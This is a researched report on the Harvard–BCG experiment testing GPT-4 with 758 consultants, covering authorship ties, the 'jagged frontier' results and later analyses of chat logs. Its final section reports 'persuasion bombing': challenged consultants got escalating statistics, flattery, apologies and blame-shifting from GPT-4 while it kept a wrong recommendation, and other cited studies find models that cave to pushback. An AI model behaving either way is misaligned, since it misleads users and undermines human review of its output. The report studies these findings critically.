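# The Harvard Digital Data Design Institute and BCG Henderson Institute experiments on generative AI at work

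## Who ran these studies, and on what terms?

In 2023, researchers from four business schools and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, ran an experiment on how generative AI affects skilled office work. In the experiment, 758 BCG consultants did sample consulting tasks, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without it. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on one set of tasks but made it worse on another task that looked about as hard. The researchers called the uneven boundary between these two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier".

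Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first released the results in September 2023 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Harvard Business School Working Paper 24-013. They published a revised version under the same title in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Some figures changed between the two, so anyone citing a number from the study needs to specify the version.

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes replies to what users type. OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023, and it was the most capable model available when the experiment took place. In a randomized experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment (here, GPT-4), so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each. Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan of its design, outcomes and analysis before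 they have results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. A working paper is a draft that scholars circulate for comment before independent experts have vetted it for a journal.

### The people and their institutions

Karim Lakhani, a Harvard Business School professor who studies innovation and AI strategy, leads the Harvard side. He founded and co-directs the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH), and he has run field experiments with NASA, Harvard Medical School and Procter & Gamble, among others. He also co-founded the Digital Data Design Institute (D^3) with Vladimir Jacimovic, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School. D^3, which began in 2022, studies the use of AI in business and brings together several Harvard laboratories, including LISH.

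Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, is a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Business School. In 2022 he wrote a LISH working paper on recruiters who worked with AI, "Falling asleep at the wheel", and the team later used its title as shorthand for relying too heavily on a machine. Edward McFowland III, an assistant professor at the school, develops statistical machine-learning methods. The other academics were Ethan Mollick from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, Katherine Kellogg from the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Hila Lifshitz from Warwick Business School in Britain. Lifshitz, listed as Lifshitz-Assaf in the 2023 working paper, also has a visiting post at LISH.

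The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's in-house think tank, was the organiser within BCG. Its global director at the time, François Candelon, is a co-author of both versions, as are Lisa Krayer and Saran Rajendran, two BCG project leaders who worked with the institute. Three of the nine authors therefore worked for the company whose staff they were studying.

### Who did what

The 2026 article lists each author's contribution. Dell'Acqua and Lakhani established the collaboration, designed and oversaw the experiment, and led the analysis and writing. Candelon played a key role in starting the collaboration. McFowland worked on all the analyses. Mollick contributed to the design and to the short training in writing prompts that some consultants received. Lifshitz and Kellogg led the qualitative part of the study. The BCG authors arranged access to the firm, made it possible to run the experiment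 there, and supported some of the analyses.

Senior BCG staff, who had once done the participants' job and now supervised it, also developed the tasks with the academics. The task that GPT-4 was meant to fail started from the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews. The consultants used GPT-4 through a purpose-built company platform that logged every prompt and reply. BCG collected the data and passed them to the author team for analysis.

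Accounts differ somewhat on who was in charge. In BCG's companion article, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) wrote that BCG designed the study with input from the six academics, who then analysed BCG's data. In the 2023 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues likewise described themselves as advising BCG on the design and execution. The contribution statement in the 2026 article gives Dell'Acqua and Lakhani the larger role, although the article's introduction keeps the earlier wording about advising.

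These accounts are compatible if BCG supplied the setting and most of the substance of the tasks, and the academics supplied the experimental structure. In an interview for CXOTalk's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, Lakhani recalled that the two teams "pushed and pulled each other quite a bit", and Candelon agreed, which suggests that neither side was taking orders. Still, the research was joint work from the beginning rather than an outside audit, and it used data that BCG gathered about its own employees.

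### From experiment to journal

Dell'Acqua and colleagues dated the experiment to spring 2023 in the working paper and to June 2023 in the 2026 article, where they added that the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April. They released the first version of the working paper on 18 September 2023. BCG published its companion article for business leaders three days later.

The relationship became formal on 7 May 2024, when the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2024) announced its first two corporate partners, BCG and JPMorgan Chase, and its first research partner, Microsoft. The corporate partnerships were to run for several years. D^3 promised to do research with the two companies, brief their top executives, and help further what it called their "aggressive AI strategies". It disclosed no sums. Candelon, who was still at BCG, praised the firm's "pioneering joint research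 with D^3" on the occasion.

He left BCG two months later, after about thirty years there. Seven2 (2024), a private equity firm in Paris, announced in July 2024 that it had hired him to lead the team that works on the performance of the companies it owns. By the time the journal article appeared, he was also an executive fellow at D^3. Rajendran had moved to Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Krayer was the only one of the three BCG authors who had stayed.

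*Organization Science* received the manuscript on 18 December 2025, accepted it on 27 January 2026 and published it online on 11 March. D^3 became the Harvard Business School AI Institute in April 2026. The institute has put its new name on some older documents, which can confuse anyone who looks them up. For example, its announcement of a research programme with Microsoft (HBS AI Institute, 2025) is dated five months before the name change.

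### Interests and safeguards

BCG sells advice on how to adopt AI, so it had a commercial reason to want a study that made AI look important. Its biography of Candelon lists both his post at the Henderson Institute and his role as a leader of the firm's AI work for technology, media and telecommunications companies. The companion article soon turns from the results to advising executives to rethink hiring and training, invest in data, and set up a laboratory for testing generative AI.

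Lakhani, one of the two people who led the study, was also advising BCG when the results first came out. The 2023 working paper discloses that he was "an advisor to Boston Consulting Group on AI Strategy and learning engagement", without giving the terms. The 2026 article does not mention this role in its acknowledgements, funding statement or author biographies. He may have given it up by then, so perhaps he had nothing current to declare.

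Harvard Business School paid for the research "in part", according to the 2023 working paper, which lists no other funder. BCG contributed in kind by offering five hours of each consultant's time, or roughly 3,800 hours for 758 people. In the 2026 article, the authors thank D^3 and the school's Division of Research and Faculty Development for financial support. By then BCG had become a corporate partner of D^3, and Lakhani was D^3's faculty chair. The partnership began too late to affect how BCG collected the data in 2023, but well before the authors submitted the paper to the journal, so it belongs in any account of their interests.

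These arrangements are normal for field experiments inside companies, which need the company's agreement. The safeguards cover some places where a conflict of interest could do damage better than they cover others.

The researchers preregistered the design, the conditions, the variables they would measure and the main lines of analysis. However, in a note to the 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues state that the plan contained neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks, where BCG's judgement counted most. The researchers also pretested the tasks over several rounds, until each fell on the intended side of GPT-4's abilities. This was a sensible way to study both kinds of effect, but it means that the experiment, even with a preregistered plan, could not estimate how much consulting work lies on either side.

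An institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, approved the project. This review mattered because the participants were employees whose performance could affect their bonuses, but it does not protect against slanted findings.

The grading was more independent than BCG's role might suggest, but not entirely independent. For the product-development exercise, the researchers hired ten MBA students, who did not know which answers came from people who had used GPT-4. For the case that GPT-4 was meant to fail, BCG consultants judged whether each answer was correct, but the right answer was fixed in advance, which left them little room for favouritism. GPT-4's separate grades matched the human ones more than 97% of the time. The researchers later recruited design students with footwear experience to regrade the product exercise, also without knowing who had used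 AI, and GPT-4 users still scored higher.

The working paper began to circulate among executives more than two years before peer review, in which an editor and two referees commented on the manuscript. The main estimate of the gain in quality fell from more than 40% in the 2023 working paper to about 32% in the 2026 article. Whatever the reason for the change, the smaller figure is the one that went through review.

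BCG also published a result unflattering to its own staff. Consultants with GPT-4 did worse on the difficult case than colleagues without it, and those who had received training did worst. BCG put the word "destroy" in the title of its article and wrote that it had "put our feet to the fire".

BCG deserves some credit for reporting the drop in performance, but less than it first seems. It helped build a task on which it expected GPT-4 to mislead people, so the drop is unlikely to have surprised it. Most of the consultants who worked without AI solved the case, which reflects fairly well on the firm's recruits. A technology that is powerful but can mislead its users is good for consulting firms, because companies that could use it without help would have less need for them. BCG also reported that the training failed, which is a more awkward finding because the firm helps clients retrain their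 workforces (Krayer's own client work includes large-scale training programmes).

On balance, the ties between the two institutions give readers little reason to distrust the measured differences between the groups, but more reason to be cautious about the choice of tasks and the lessons BCG drew for executives.

### Which studies are joint work

Several later studies involve some of the same people, and it is easy to credit Harvard with BCG's work or the reverse. Steven Randazzo, who had helped interview participants in the 2023 experiment, is first author of two working papers from 2025. One is about how consultants in that experiment used GPT-4, and the other is about what happened when they tried to check its answers. Candelon is a co-author of the first paper but not the second.

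BCG ran its next large experiment without Lakhani's group. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, tested whether consultants could use generative AI for work outside their own skills. Their academic partner was Emma Wiles of Boston University, and 480 consultants took part, according to BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* (2024). BCG (2024) compared the consultants' results with those of 44 of its data scientists, who worked without AI. Goel, Sohoni and Krayer (2025) described another Henderson Institute experiment, on AI tutoring, in *How Gen AI Could Transform Learning and Development*. The article appeared in the magazine *Harvard Business Review*, but this does not mean that Harvard researchers ran the study.

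Lakhani, Dell'Acqua and others meanwhile used their methods at the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied teamwork among 776 professionals there.

| Study | Authors' institutions include | Data | Joint Harvard and BCG work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023 working paper; Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2026 article | Harvard, Wharton, MIT, Warwick, BCG | 758 BCG consultants | Yes |
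| Randazzo and colleagues, 2025, on ways of working with GPT-4 | Harvard, Wharton, MIT, Warwick; Candelon, formerly of BCG | Consultants from the 2023 experiment | Yes |
| Randazzo and colleagues, 2025, on checking GPT-4's answers | Harvard, MIT, Warwick | Consultants from the 2023 experiment | In part: BCG's consultants, but none of the three BCG authors |
| Sack and colleagues, 2024 | BCG, Boston University | 480 BCG consultants, with 44 BCG data scientists for comparison | No: BCG without Harvard |
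| Goel and colleagues, 2025 | BCG | A BCG Henderson Institute experiment on AI tutoring | No: BCG without Harvard |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2025 | Harvard, Wharton, Warwick | 776 Procter & Gamble professionals | No: Harvard without BCG |

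## What did the 2023 experiment test, and what did it find?

In spring 2023, BCG's global chief executive invited the firm's individual contributors, the consultants who do client work without leading a team, by email to join a study of how generative AI would affect their work. The 852 people who signed up filled in a survey about their background, personality and attitude to technology. They received the tasks about a month later, and 758 of them finished, roughly 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. Each did the five hours of work in one sitting, with breaks, during a five-week period in May and June.

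The researchers randomly assigned 385 of these consultants to an exercise in developing a new shoe, and the other 373 to a case about a clothing company's brands. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which measured their starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned people to do the main task without AI (the control group), with GPT-4 (GPT only), or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts (GPT + overview). They balanced the six resulting groups, of 119 to 130 people each, on gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to technology and whether people were native English speakers.

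The training, which Candelon and colleagues described as "tell, show, and do," took about half an hour. Consultants learned some good practices, saw an example, and then tried GPT-4 on the task they had just finished. Those about to do the clothing case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such problems.

BCG gave everyone who made an honest effort an "office contribution" credit that counted towards their annual bonus, and supervisors were told who the top 20% were. In the 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that the bottom 5% lost the credit. Participants got no reward for working faster, which matches how BCG normally evaluates people, since it doesn't consider how many hours they spend on work that arrives on time.

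### The two tasks

Consultants in the shoe exercise warmed up with five questions about a new drink. They then had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about developing a shoe, from first idea to launch. They had to propose at least ten ideas for a market or sport that existing shoes serve badly, choose one, describe a prototype, divide the market into segments, write slogans, plan a focus group, and draft a press release and a rousing memo to employees. For the last question, they outlined a 2,500-word magazine article about the process. An executive at a large footwear company told the researchers that these steps almost exactly matched the company's own. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question.

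The clothing case concerned a fictitious company, Kleding, with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. Its chief executive could invest in only one of them to increase revenue. Consultants received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

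The spreadsheet seemed to contain enough to settle the case, but details in the interview notes changed what the numbers meant. A consultant who combined the two would reach a different conclusion from GPT-4's. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the surface figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Consultants using GPT-4 could still solve the case by working out the answer themselves or by pressing the model to reason through the problem.

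### What the "jagged technological frontier" means

The researchers meant the shoe exercise to lie inside the jagged frontier, where AI helps people, and the Kleding case to lie outside it, where AI makes their work worse. In their diagram, tasks that people find about equally hard fall on both sides of the frontier, so a consultant who judges GPT-4's chances by how hard a task feels will sometimes be wrong.

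Dell'Acqua and colleagues changed their definition of the frontier slightly between versions. In the working paper's abstract, they wrote about tasks that AI can or cannot do, but in the 2026 article's abstract they wrote about tasks on which AI assistance improves or worsens performance. If "outside the frontier" simply means that AI makes people perform worse, then it is true by definition that GPT-4 made people perform worse outside the frontier.

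In practice, the researchers avoided this circularity by sorting the tasks in advance according to what GPT-4 produced from simple prompts. This left open what consultants would do with GPT-4's output.

### Results inside the frontier

The control group completed 82% of the 18 shoe questions, the GPT only group 91%, and the GPT + overview group 93%. The average gain was about 10 percentage points, or 12.2% of the control group's rate. Both versions report the 12.2% figure.

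Nobody could leave the shoe exercise early, so the researchers measured speed by when people reached the last question. The control group took about 84 minutes on average, compared with 61 for GPT only and 65 for GPT + overview, so GPT-4 users took 25.1% less time overall. The control group had about six minutes left for the last question, which was the longest, while GPT-4 users had 25 minutes or more. Some of GPT-4's advantage on that question may have come from the extra time.

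The completion and speed results are the same in both versions, but the quality results are not.

| Shoe exercise | 2023 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders per answer | Two, from BCG or an MBA programme | Three, all MBA students |
| Control group's mean score (out of 10) | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Gain, GPT only | 1.56 points (38%) | 1.31 points (29.9%) |
| Gain, GPT + overview | 1.75 points (42.5%) | 1.48 points (33.9%) |
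| Headline gain in quality | More than 40% | About 32% |
| Gain over own first score, lower half | 43% | 31% |
| Gain over own first score, upper half | 17% | 11% |

The 31% and 11% come from Harvard Business School's summary of the 2026 article, which itself shows the two halves only in a chart.

The most likely reason for the lower headline figure is the change in human grading. Both versions have the same number of participants and the same point gains when GPT-4 did the grading. The new human grades were higher for the control group and showed a smaller gap between it and the GPT-4 users. The smaller gap accounts for about 70% of the drop from 40% to 32%, and the control group's higher grades account for the rest. The new grades may also explain the lower figures for the two halves, but this is less certain, because Candelon and colleagues wrote that they used GPT-4's grades to compare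 people's first and second tasks.

Percentages are a poor way to express these gains because they depend on the control group's average score. GPT-4 graded the control group much higher, at about 7.1 out of 10 on average, so gains of 1.2 to 1.3 points came to only 17% to 19%. The test statistics in the 2026 article allow a comparison that depends less on the scale, and by that measure the effect is very large. A randomly chosen consultant from the GPT only group has a better score than a randomly chosen consultant from the control group about 93% of the time. For the GPT + overview group, the figure is about 98%.

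Better grades might still reflect the graders' preference for fluent prose. Regrading by design students, whom the researchers call shoe design experts, helps to test this. When these students rated single ideas from the first question for creativity alone, the ideas from GPT-4 users scored only 11.7% (GPT only) and 14% (GPT + overview) higher than the control group's. When three of them graded all 18 answers, the gains were about 36% and 39%, larger than the MBA students had found.

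Dell'Acqua and colleagues treat this agreement as strong evidence that AI-written text had not simply fooled the graders. They also found that spelling and grammar mistakes explained almost none of the gain. But MBA students and design students may like the same polished style. The much smaller effect for single ideas also suggests that GPT-4 helped more with developing and presenting an idea than with coming up with it.

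### Better ideas, but more alike

The two 2023 texts also report a drawback of using GPT-4 in the shoe exercise. GPT-4 users had ideas that were more alike than the control group's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a Google program to turn text into 512 numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close each person's shoe ideas were to those of others in the same group. The ideas from 100 separate ChatGPT sessions, with no person involved beyond the initial prompt, were the most alike.

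Candelon and colleagues at BCG reported that GPT-4 users' ideas were 41% less diverse than those of people working without it. They also reported that the two groups' ideas overlapped by less than 10%, so a company could get a wider range by collecting ideas from both.

A company that needs one good shoe may not mind if most of the ideas it rejects are similar. In the working paper, the researchers cautioned that less variety across all ten ideas does not mean less variety among the best ones. The analysis of variety does not appear in the main text of the 2026 article.

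### Results outside the frontier

On the Kleding case, 84.4% of the control group chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of the GPT-only group and 60% of the GPT + overview group. The running text of both versions gives the control group's figure as 84.5%.

This result has been reported both as a gap of 19 percentage points and as "23% worse", and both figures are correct. The two GPT-4 groups' rates of correct answers were 13.9 and 24.5 percentage points below the control group's, an average gap of about 19 points. Candelon and colleagues divided this gap by the control group's rate of 84.4% to get BCG's "23% worse" (19.2 / 84.4 = 0.227). The abstract of the 2026 article confuses the two measures when it describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be right. It should be 19 percentage points, as in the article's discussion. About 15% of the control group got the case wrong, against 35%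 of GPT-4 users, so the error rate more than doubled.

GPT-4 users also finished sooner. The control group spent about 38 minutes on the case, the GPT-only group 31, and the GPT + overview group 26. Everyone had an hour and gained nothing by finishing early, so lack of time does not explain the mistakes.

Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was. The control group averaged 5.86 out of 10, GPT only 6.90 and GPT + overview 7.33. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this measure "recommendation quality", even though a wrong recommendation could score well on it. They renamed it "subjective coherence quality" in the 2026 article.

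GPT-4 users received higher coherence scores even when they chose the wrong brand. This is worrying for managers who judge memos by how well they read, but the size of the advantage among wrong answers is uncertain. Only 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, and they may have been weaker or more careless than the colleagues whom GPT-4 misled. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the people in each group who made mistakes.

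### What the design can and cannot support

The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4 caused the differences between its users and the control group, but less support for the broader conclusions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that all the main differences remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons. Of the participants with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once.

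The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, the Kleding case. The 373 consultants who did it provide plenty of evidence about that case, but it is a single example of such work. In the working paper, the researchers wrote that it was "difficult to design a task" on which skilled people would consistently beat GPT-4. This suggests that, among exercises that fit into an hour, such tasks may already have been uncommon in 2023.

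In the 2026 article, they call the use of a single task "an inherent limitation", but argue that even one such challenge can do disproportionate harm if people rely too heavily on AI. This defence is fair because the claim is modest, and the case does show that capable, motivated professionals can do worse with AI on a problem that most of their colleagues solve without it.

The experiment does not show which kinds of work are risky. Candelon and colleagues distinguished creative product innovation, where GPT-4 helped, from business problem solving, where it did harm. But the shoe exercise included analytical questions, and GPT-4 users did better on those too. The two exercises also differed in their materials, their grading and whether a single right answer existed, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

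The frontier was not in the preregistered plan, so it is better read as an interpretation of the results than as a prediction the experiment confirmed. Calling it "jagged" also implies that tasks on either side look equally hard. The researchers designed the two exercises to be similarly complex, but no consultant did both, so the experiment did not test whether people could tell them apart.

Trained consultants did considerably worse on the Kleding case than other GPT-4 users, but the gap may be due to chance. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.082), and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. A rough 95% range for the effect runs from 1 percentage point in favour of training to 22 points against it. Candelon and colleagues called the result "even more puzzling" and wondered whether training had made the consultants overconfident.

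There is better evidence that training failed to protect people, since the trained group did clearly worse than the control group despite the warning. On the shoe exercise, training improved quality slightly, and the evidence for this is stronger (p = 0.014).

Among consultants who had GPT-4, those who scored in the lower half on the first task improved more on the second than those in the upper half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore suggest that generative AI may be "a significant equalizer".

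A single score reflects luck as well as skill. Some people land in the lower half because they had a bad half-hour and would probably do better next time without any help, while some in the upper half were lucky and would probably do worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make the lower half appear to gain more even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally.

The first score does seem to predict the second only weakly. Across all 385 consultants, after controlling for GPT-4 access, an extra point on the drinks task was associated with only 0.17 of a point more on the shoe exercise. GPT-4 itself may have weakened the link by raising the scores of less skilled consultants, but that cannot be assumed because it is what the comparison needs to establish. A better test would compare GPT-4 users with the control group within each half. The finding that stronger consultants also benefited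 is more secure, because regression to the mean cannot explain why the upper half improved too.

Another reason for doubt is that quality scores in the 2026 article were more spread out among GPT-4 users than in the control group. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.61 for GPT only, 0.52 for GPT + overview and 0.45 for the control group. Candelon and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the variance in performance, but BCG seems to have compared the first task with the second rather than GPT-4 users with the control group. An average over 18 answers will usually vary less than an average over five, with or without AI.

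The title of both versions includes the phrase "field experimental evidence", but in the text of the 2026 article the researchers call the study a "laboratory-in-the-field" experiment. The second label is more accurate because the participants were real consultants but worked alone on invented companies, with no client to question and no colleague to check the result.

The researchers reply that their design went beyond the usual experiment because the participants' careers were at stake and BCG's leaders helped build the tasks around skills the firm evaluates. They surveyed 11 BCG managing directors and partners, who confirmed that these skills matter in hiring and promotion. The survey supports the choice of skills, but it cannot show how consultants would use GPT-4 over a project lasting weeks. The researchers add that the results may differ for senior managers, for people who choose whether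 to use AI, and in jobs that reward speed.

Lokad, a software company, complained on its blog that the researchers measured the quality of the output but not its cost. They recorded how long people took, but did not compare the price of a consultant's time with the price of GPT-4. They also did not report quality grades for GPT-4 working alone, although they had its shoe ideas from the 100 ChatGPT sessions. Without those grades, the experiment does not show how much the consultants added to what GPT-4 could produce by itself.

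## How did the consultants use GPT-4, and why did checking its answers often fail?

The researchers could see from BCG's logs how people had used GPT-4 on the Kleding case. They have since written three more papers about those users, two based mainly on the chat logs and one on interviews from the summer of 2023. These papers are new analyses of the same experiment, not replications. They share its model, firm and single case, so agreement between them does not make the original result more certain.

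### Centaurs, Cyborgs and Self-Automators

In 2023, the researchers described two ways of working with GPT-4. Centaurs gave it some steps of the job and did the others themselves. Cyborgs mixed their own work with GPT-4's throughout. In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a Harvard Business School working paper dated December 2025, Randazzo and colleagues added a third group, the Self-Automators, who gave GPT-4 nearly the whole job and changed little of what it produced.

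*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 5,000 exchanges with GPT-4 by 244 consultants, almost everyone who had the model for the case. The researchers sorted the consultants by whether the person or GPT-4 chose what needed doing, and which of them worked out how to do it. Centaurs made both decisions themselves. Cyborgs chose what to do but left much of the "how" to GPT-4, and Self-Automators left both decisions to it. Nobody let GPT-4 set the tasks and then worked out the methods alone.

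*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one Centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017 and then did the calculation in Excel. A typical Cyborg broke the case into parts, gave GPT-4 a role to play, gave it more data to redo an analysis, and objected when its answers contradicted each other. A typical Self-Automator pasted all the material into a single prompt, and 44% of Self-Automators handed in GPT-4's text unchanged.

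| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-Automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 244 (rounded) | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | The consultant | The consultant | Left to GPT-4 |
| Who chose how to do it | Largely left to GPT-4 | The consultant | Left to GPT-4 |
| Choice of the right brand | Less accurate than Centaurs | Most accurate | Less accurate than Centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | About equal to Centaurs | About equal to Cyborgs | Lowest |
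| Skill gained, according to the researchers | Using AI | Business analysis | Neither |

The summaries for general readers rank the three types by accuracy but don't give percentages, so the size of the Centaurs' lead is unclear. There were only about 34 Centaurs, so their share of correct answers has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, and a modest lead could easily be luck.

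A large lead for the Centaurs would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random but the consultants chose how to use it. Centaurs may have been better at this kind of analysis to begin with. Some consultants may also have looked like Centaurs in the logs because they had already spotted the crucial detail in the interview notes and had little left to ask GPT-4. Centaurs also seem to have had different attitudes. Walsh reported in *3 ways to use AI*, an article for MIT Sloan, that their answers in follow-up interviews suggested they were partly trying to avoid becoming too reliant on AI. Some felt uneasy about taking credit for text that a machine had written. The consultants' scores on the first task, which they did without AI, could help separate the effect of ability from that of method.

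Centaurs had an advantage on this case because they left less of the analysis to GPT-4 and were therefore less exposed to the case's trap. On the shoe exercise, Self-Automators might have lost little or nothing by handing the work to GPT-4.

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues write that the consultants were not given different instructions about how to work with AI. This seems to conflict with the training that the GPT + overview group had just completed. Because the researchers assigned that training at random, comparing the mix of types among trained and untrained consultants would show whether an employer can change how people use AI. The researchers advise companies to encourage Centaur behaviour when mistakes would have serious consequences, but the experiment did not test whether Self-Automators who received that advice would become as accurate as Centaurs.

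Graders found the Self-Automators' memos the least persuasive, and those memos were the closest to what GPT-4 could write by itself. This suggests that the other consultants added something of their own, although here too the groups may have differed in ability from the start.

The claims about skill have the weakest support. The researchers say that Centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, Cyborgs learned to work with AI (they call this "newskilling"), and Self-Automators learned neither. But GPT-4 users spent only about half an hour on the case on average, and the evidence is what they typed and what they later said in interviews. People may well learn little from work they hand over, but to measure this, researchers would have to test them afterwards without AI, as BCG did in a later experiment.

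Lifshitz thinks the 27% figure may be too low for office workers in general, because these consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. But they were writing to the chief executive of a fictional company, and some might have been more careful with a real client.

### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a second 2025 working paper by Randazzo and colleagues, examines consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it in the chat. The researchers found that when challenged, GPT-4 often argued harder for its original recommendation, even when that recommendation was wrong. They call this "persuasion bombing".

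The researchers searched the logs for the consultants' attempts to validate GPT-4's answers, which included checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency and disagreeing outright. They then labelled the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: to the speaker's credibility (ethos), logic (logos) and emotion (pathos).

Accounts of the paper differ on how many consultants it covers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, while Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, gives 72. Both figures could be right if 244 people had GPT-4 for the case and 72 of them tried to check its answers. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, which almost certainly came from all 244. Otherwise the 72 would have written about 60 prompts each, most of them in well under an hour. The "nearly 5,000" exchanges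 in the paper on working styles are probably a rougher count of the same logs. Skills4Good AI, a training company, puts the number of validation attempts at 132, or fewer than two for each of the 72.

About 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged it in the chat, although some may have checked its claims against the spreadsheet, which the logs would not record. There were about twice as many Cyborgs as people who tried to validate anything, so at least half of the Cyborgs did not do the checking that the researchers list among the typical Cyborg practices. GPT-4 therefore cannot have argued most users out of an objection on this case, because they raised none.

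The researchers describe GPT-4's replies to consultants who did object as escalating in three stages. GPT-4 first gave more statistics and analysis to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, GPT-4 combined claims to credibility with more argument and friendlier language.

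Walsh gives examples of each appeal. GPT-4's appeals to credibility included apologising for the confusion after a challenge and then shifting the blame to the consultant with the words "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Its appeals to logic included comparisons between the brands with precise-looking figures, which made a weak case seem rigorous. Its emotional appeals included telling a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and using "we", as if the two were partners. These replies could easily make a consultant feel that GPT-4 had taken the objection seriously, even though its conclusion had not changed.

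The evidence for the later stages must come from fewer people than the 72 in the headline. If each of the 132 attempts was a single challenge, at most 30 consultants can have made three or more. Skills4Good AI says pushback led to escalation "without exception", but Walsh says it "often" did. Walsh's wording is more believable, because pressing GPT-4 to reason through the case could also lead users to the right answer.

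It is also hard to tell persuasion from an ordinary answer. If a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify a recommendation, supporting arguments and more data are a reasonable reply. The extra material becomes a problem when nobody asked for it, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested analysis that could overwhelm users.

Lifshitz attributes the behaviour to a design meant for "adoption and stickiness". Chat logs cannot show why OpenAI trained GPT-4 as it did, and part of the behaviour has a simpler explanation. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its first answer. If that answer missed the decisive detail in the interview notes, a general challenge such as "are you sure?" gives the model no new information. Pointing to the detail would be a much better test.

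### Is human oversight "compromised"?

Companies often try to manage AI's mistakes by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Lifshitz told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which is a very broad conclusion to draw from 72 people and one case.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that the researchers had studied OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. The best reply is that newer systems are at least as persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans could research their topics in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seemed to come from supplying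 more information faster, much like the first stage of persuasion bombing. Coached experts could match the AI when it was limited to human speed and message length.

But those systems were competing to persuade people, whereas GPT-4 was supposed to be helping the consultants. The experiments show that newer AI can overwhelm people with arguments, but they don't show that it does so whenever a user checks its work. Several recent tests found the opposite fault, that models give in too easily. University of Arizona News reported in 2026 that seven models gave in to pressure from misinformed users. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

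If a model changes its answers too easily when challenged, or never changes them, its reaction is a poor guide to whether an answer was right. This is the strongest defence of the paper's practical advice, because it holds even if GPT-4's particular habit has disappeared.

Challenging a model is still often worthwhile. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, reports that Stanford researchers analysed 249,834 real conversations from Anthropic's usage data and found that, when something had gone wrong, challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time. A productive exchange may still end in a wrong answer, but the figure suggests that pushback doesn't generally backfire. The Kleding case was a harder test than most everyday work.

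Downes also doubted that the case had a "correct" answer, and wrote that as a business student he might defend his own approach against a professor too. Business cases do often allow more than one defensible choice. However, about 84% of the control group independently chose the same one of three brands, which is strong evidence that the materials supported that choice, at least for people with a consultant's training. Random assignment also shows that GPT-4 caused people to move away from that choice. Neither this effect nor the pattern of escalation depends on the official answer being correct, but the claim that escalation did harm does depend on it.

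Measuring the harm would require knowing how many of the 72 started with the right brand and dropped it after arguing with GPT-4. Comparing their accuracy with everyone else's would not be enough, since people may challenge a model because they are struggling.

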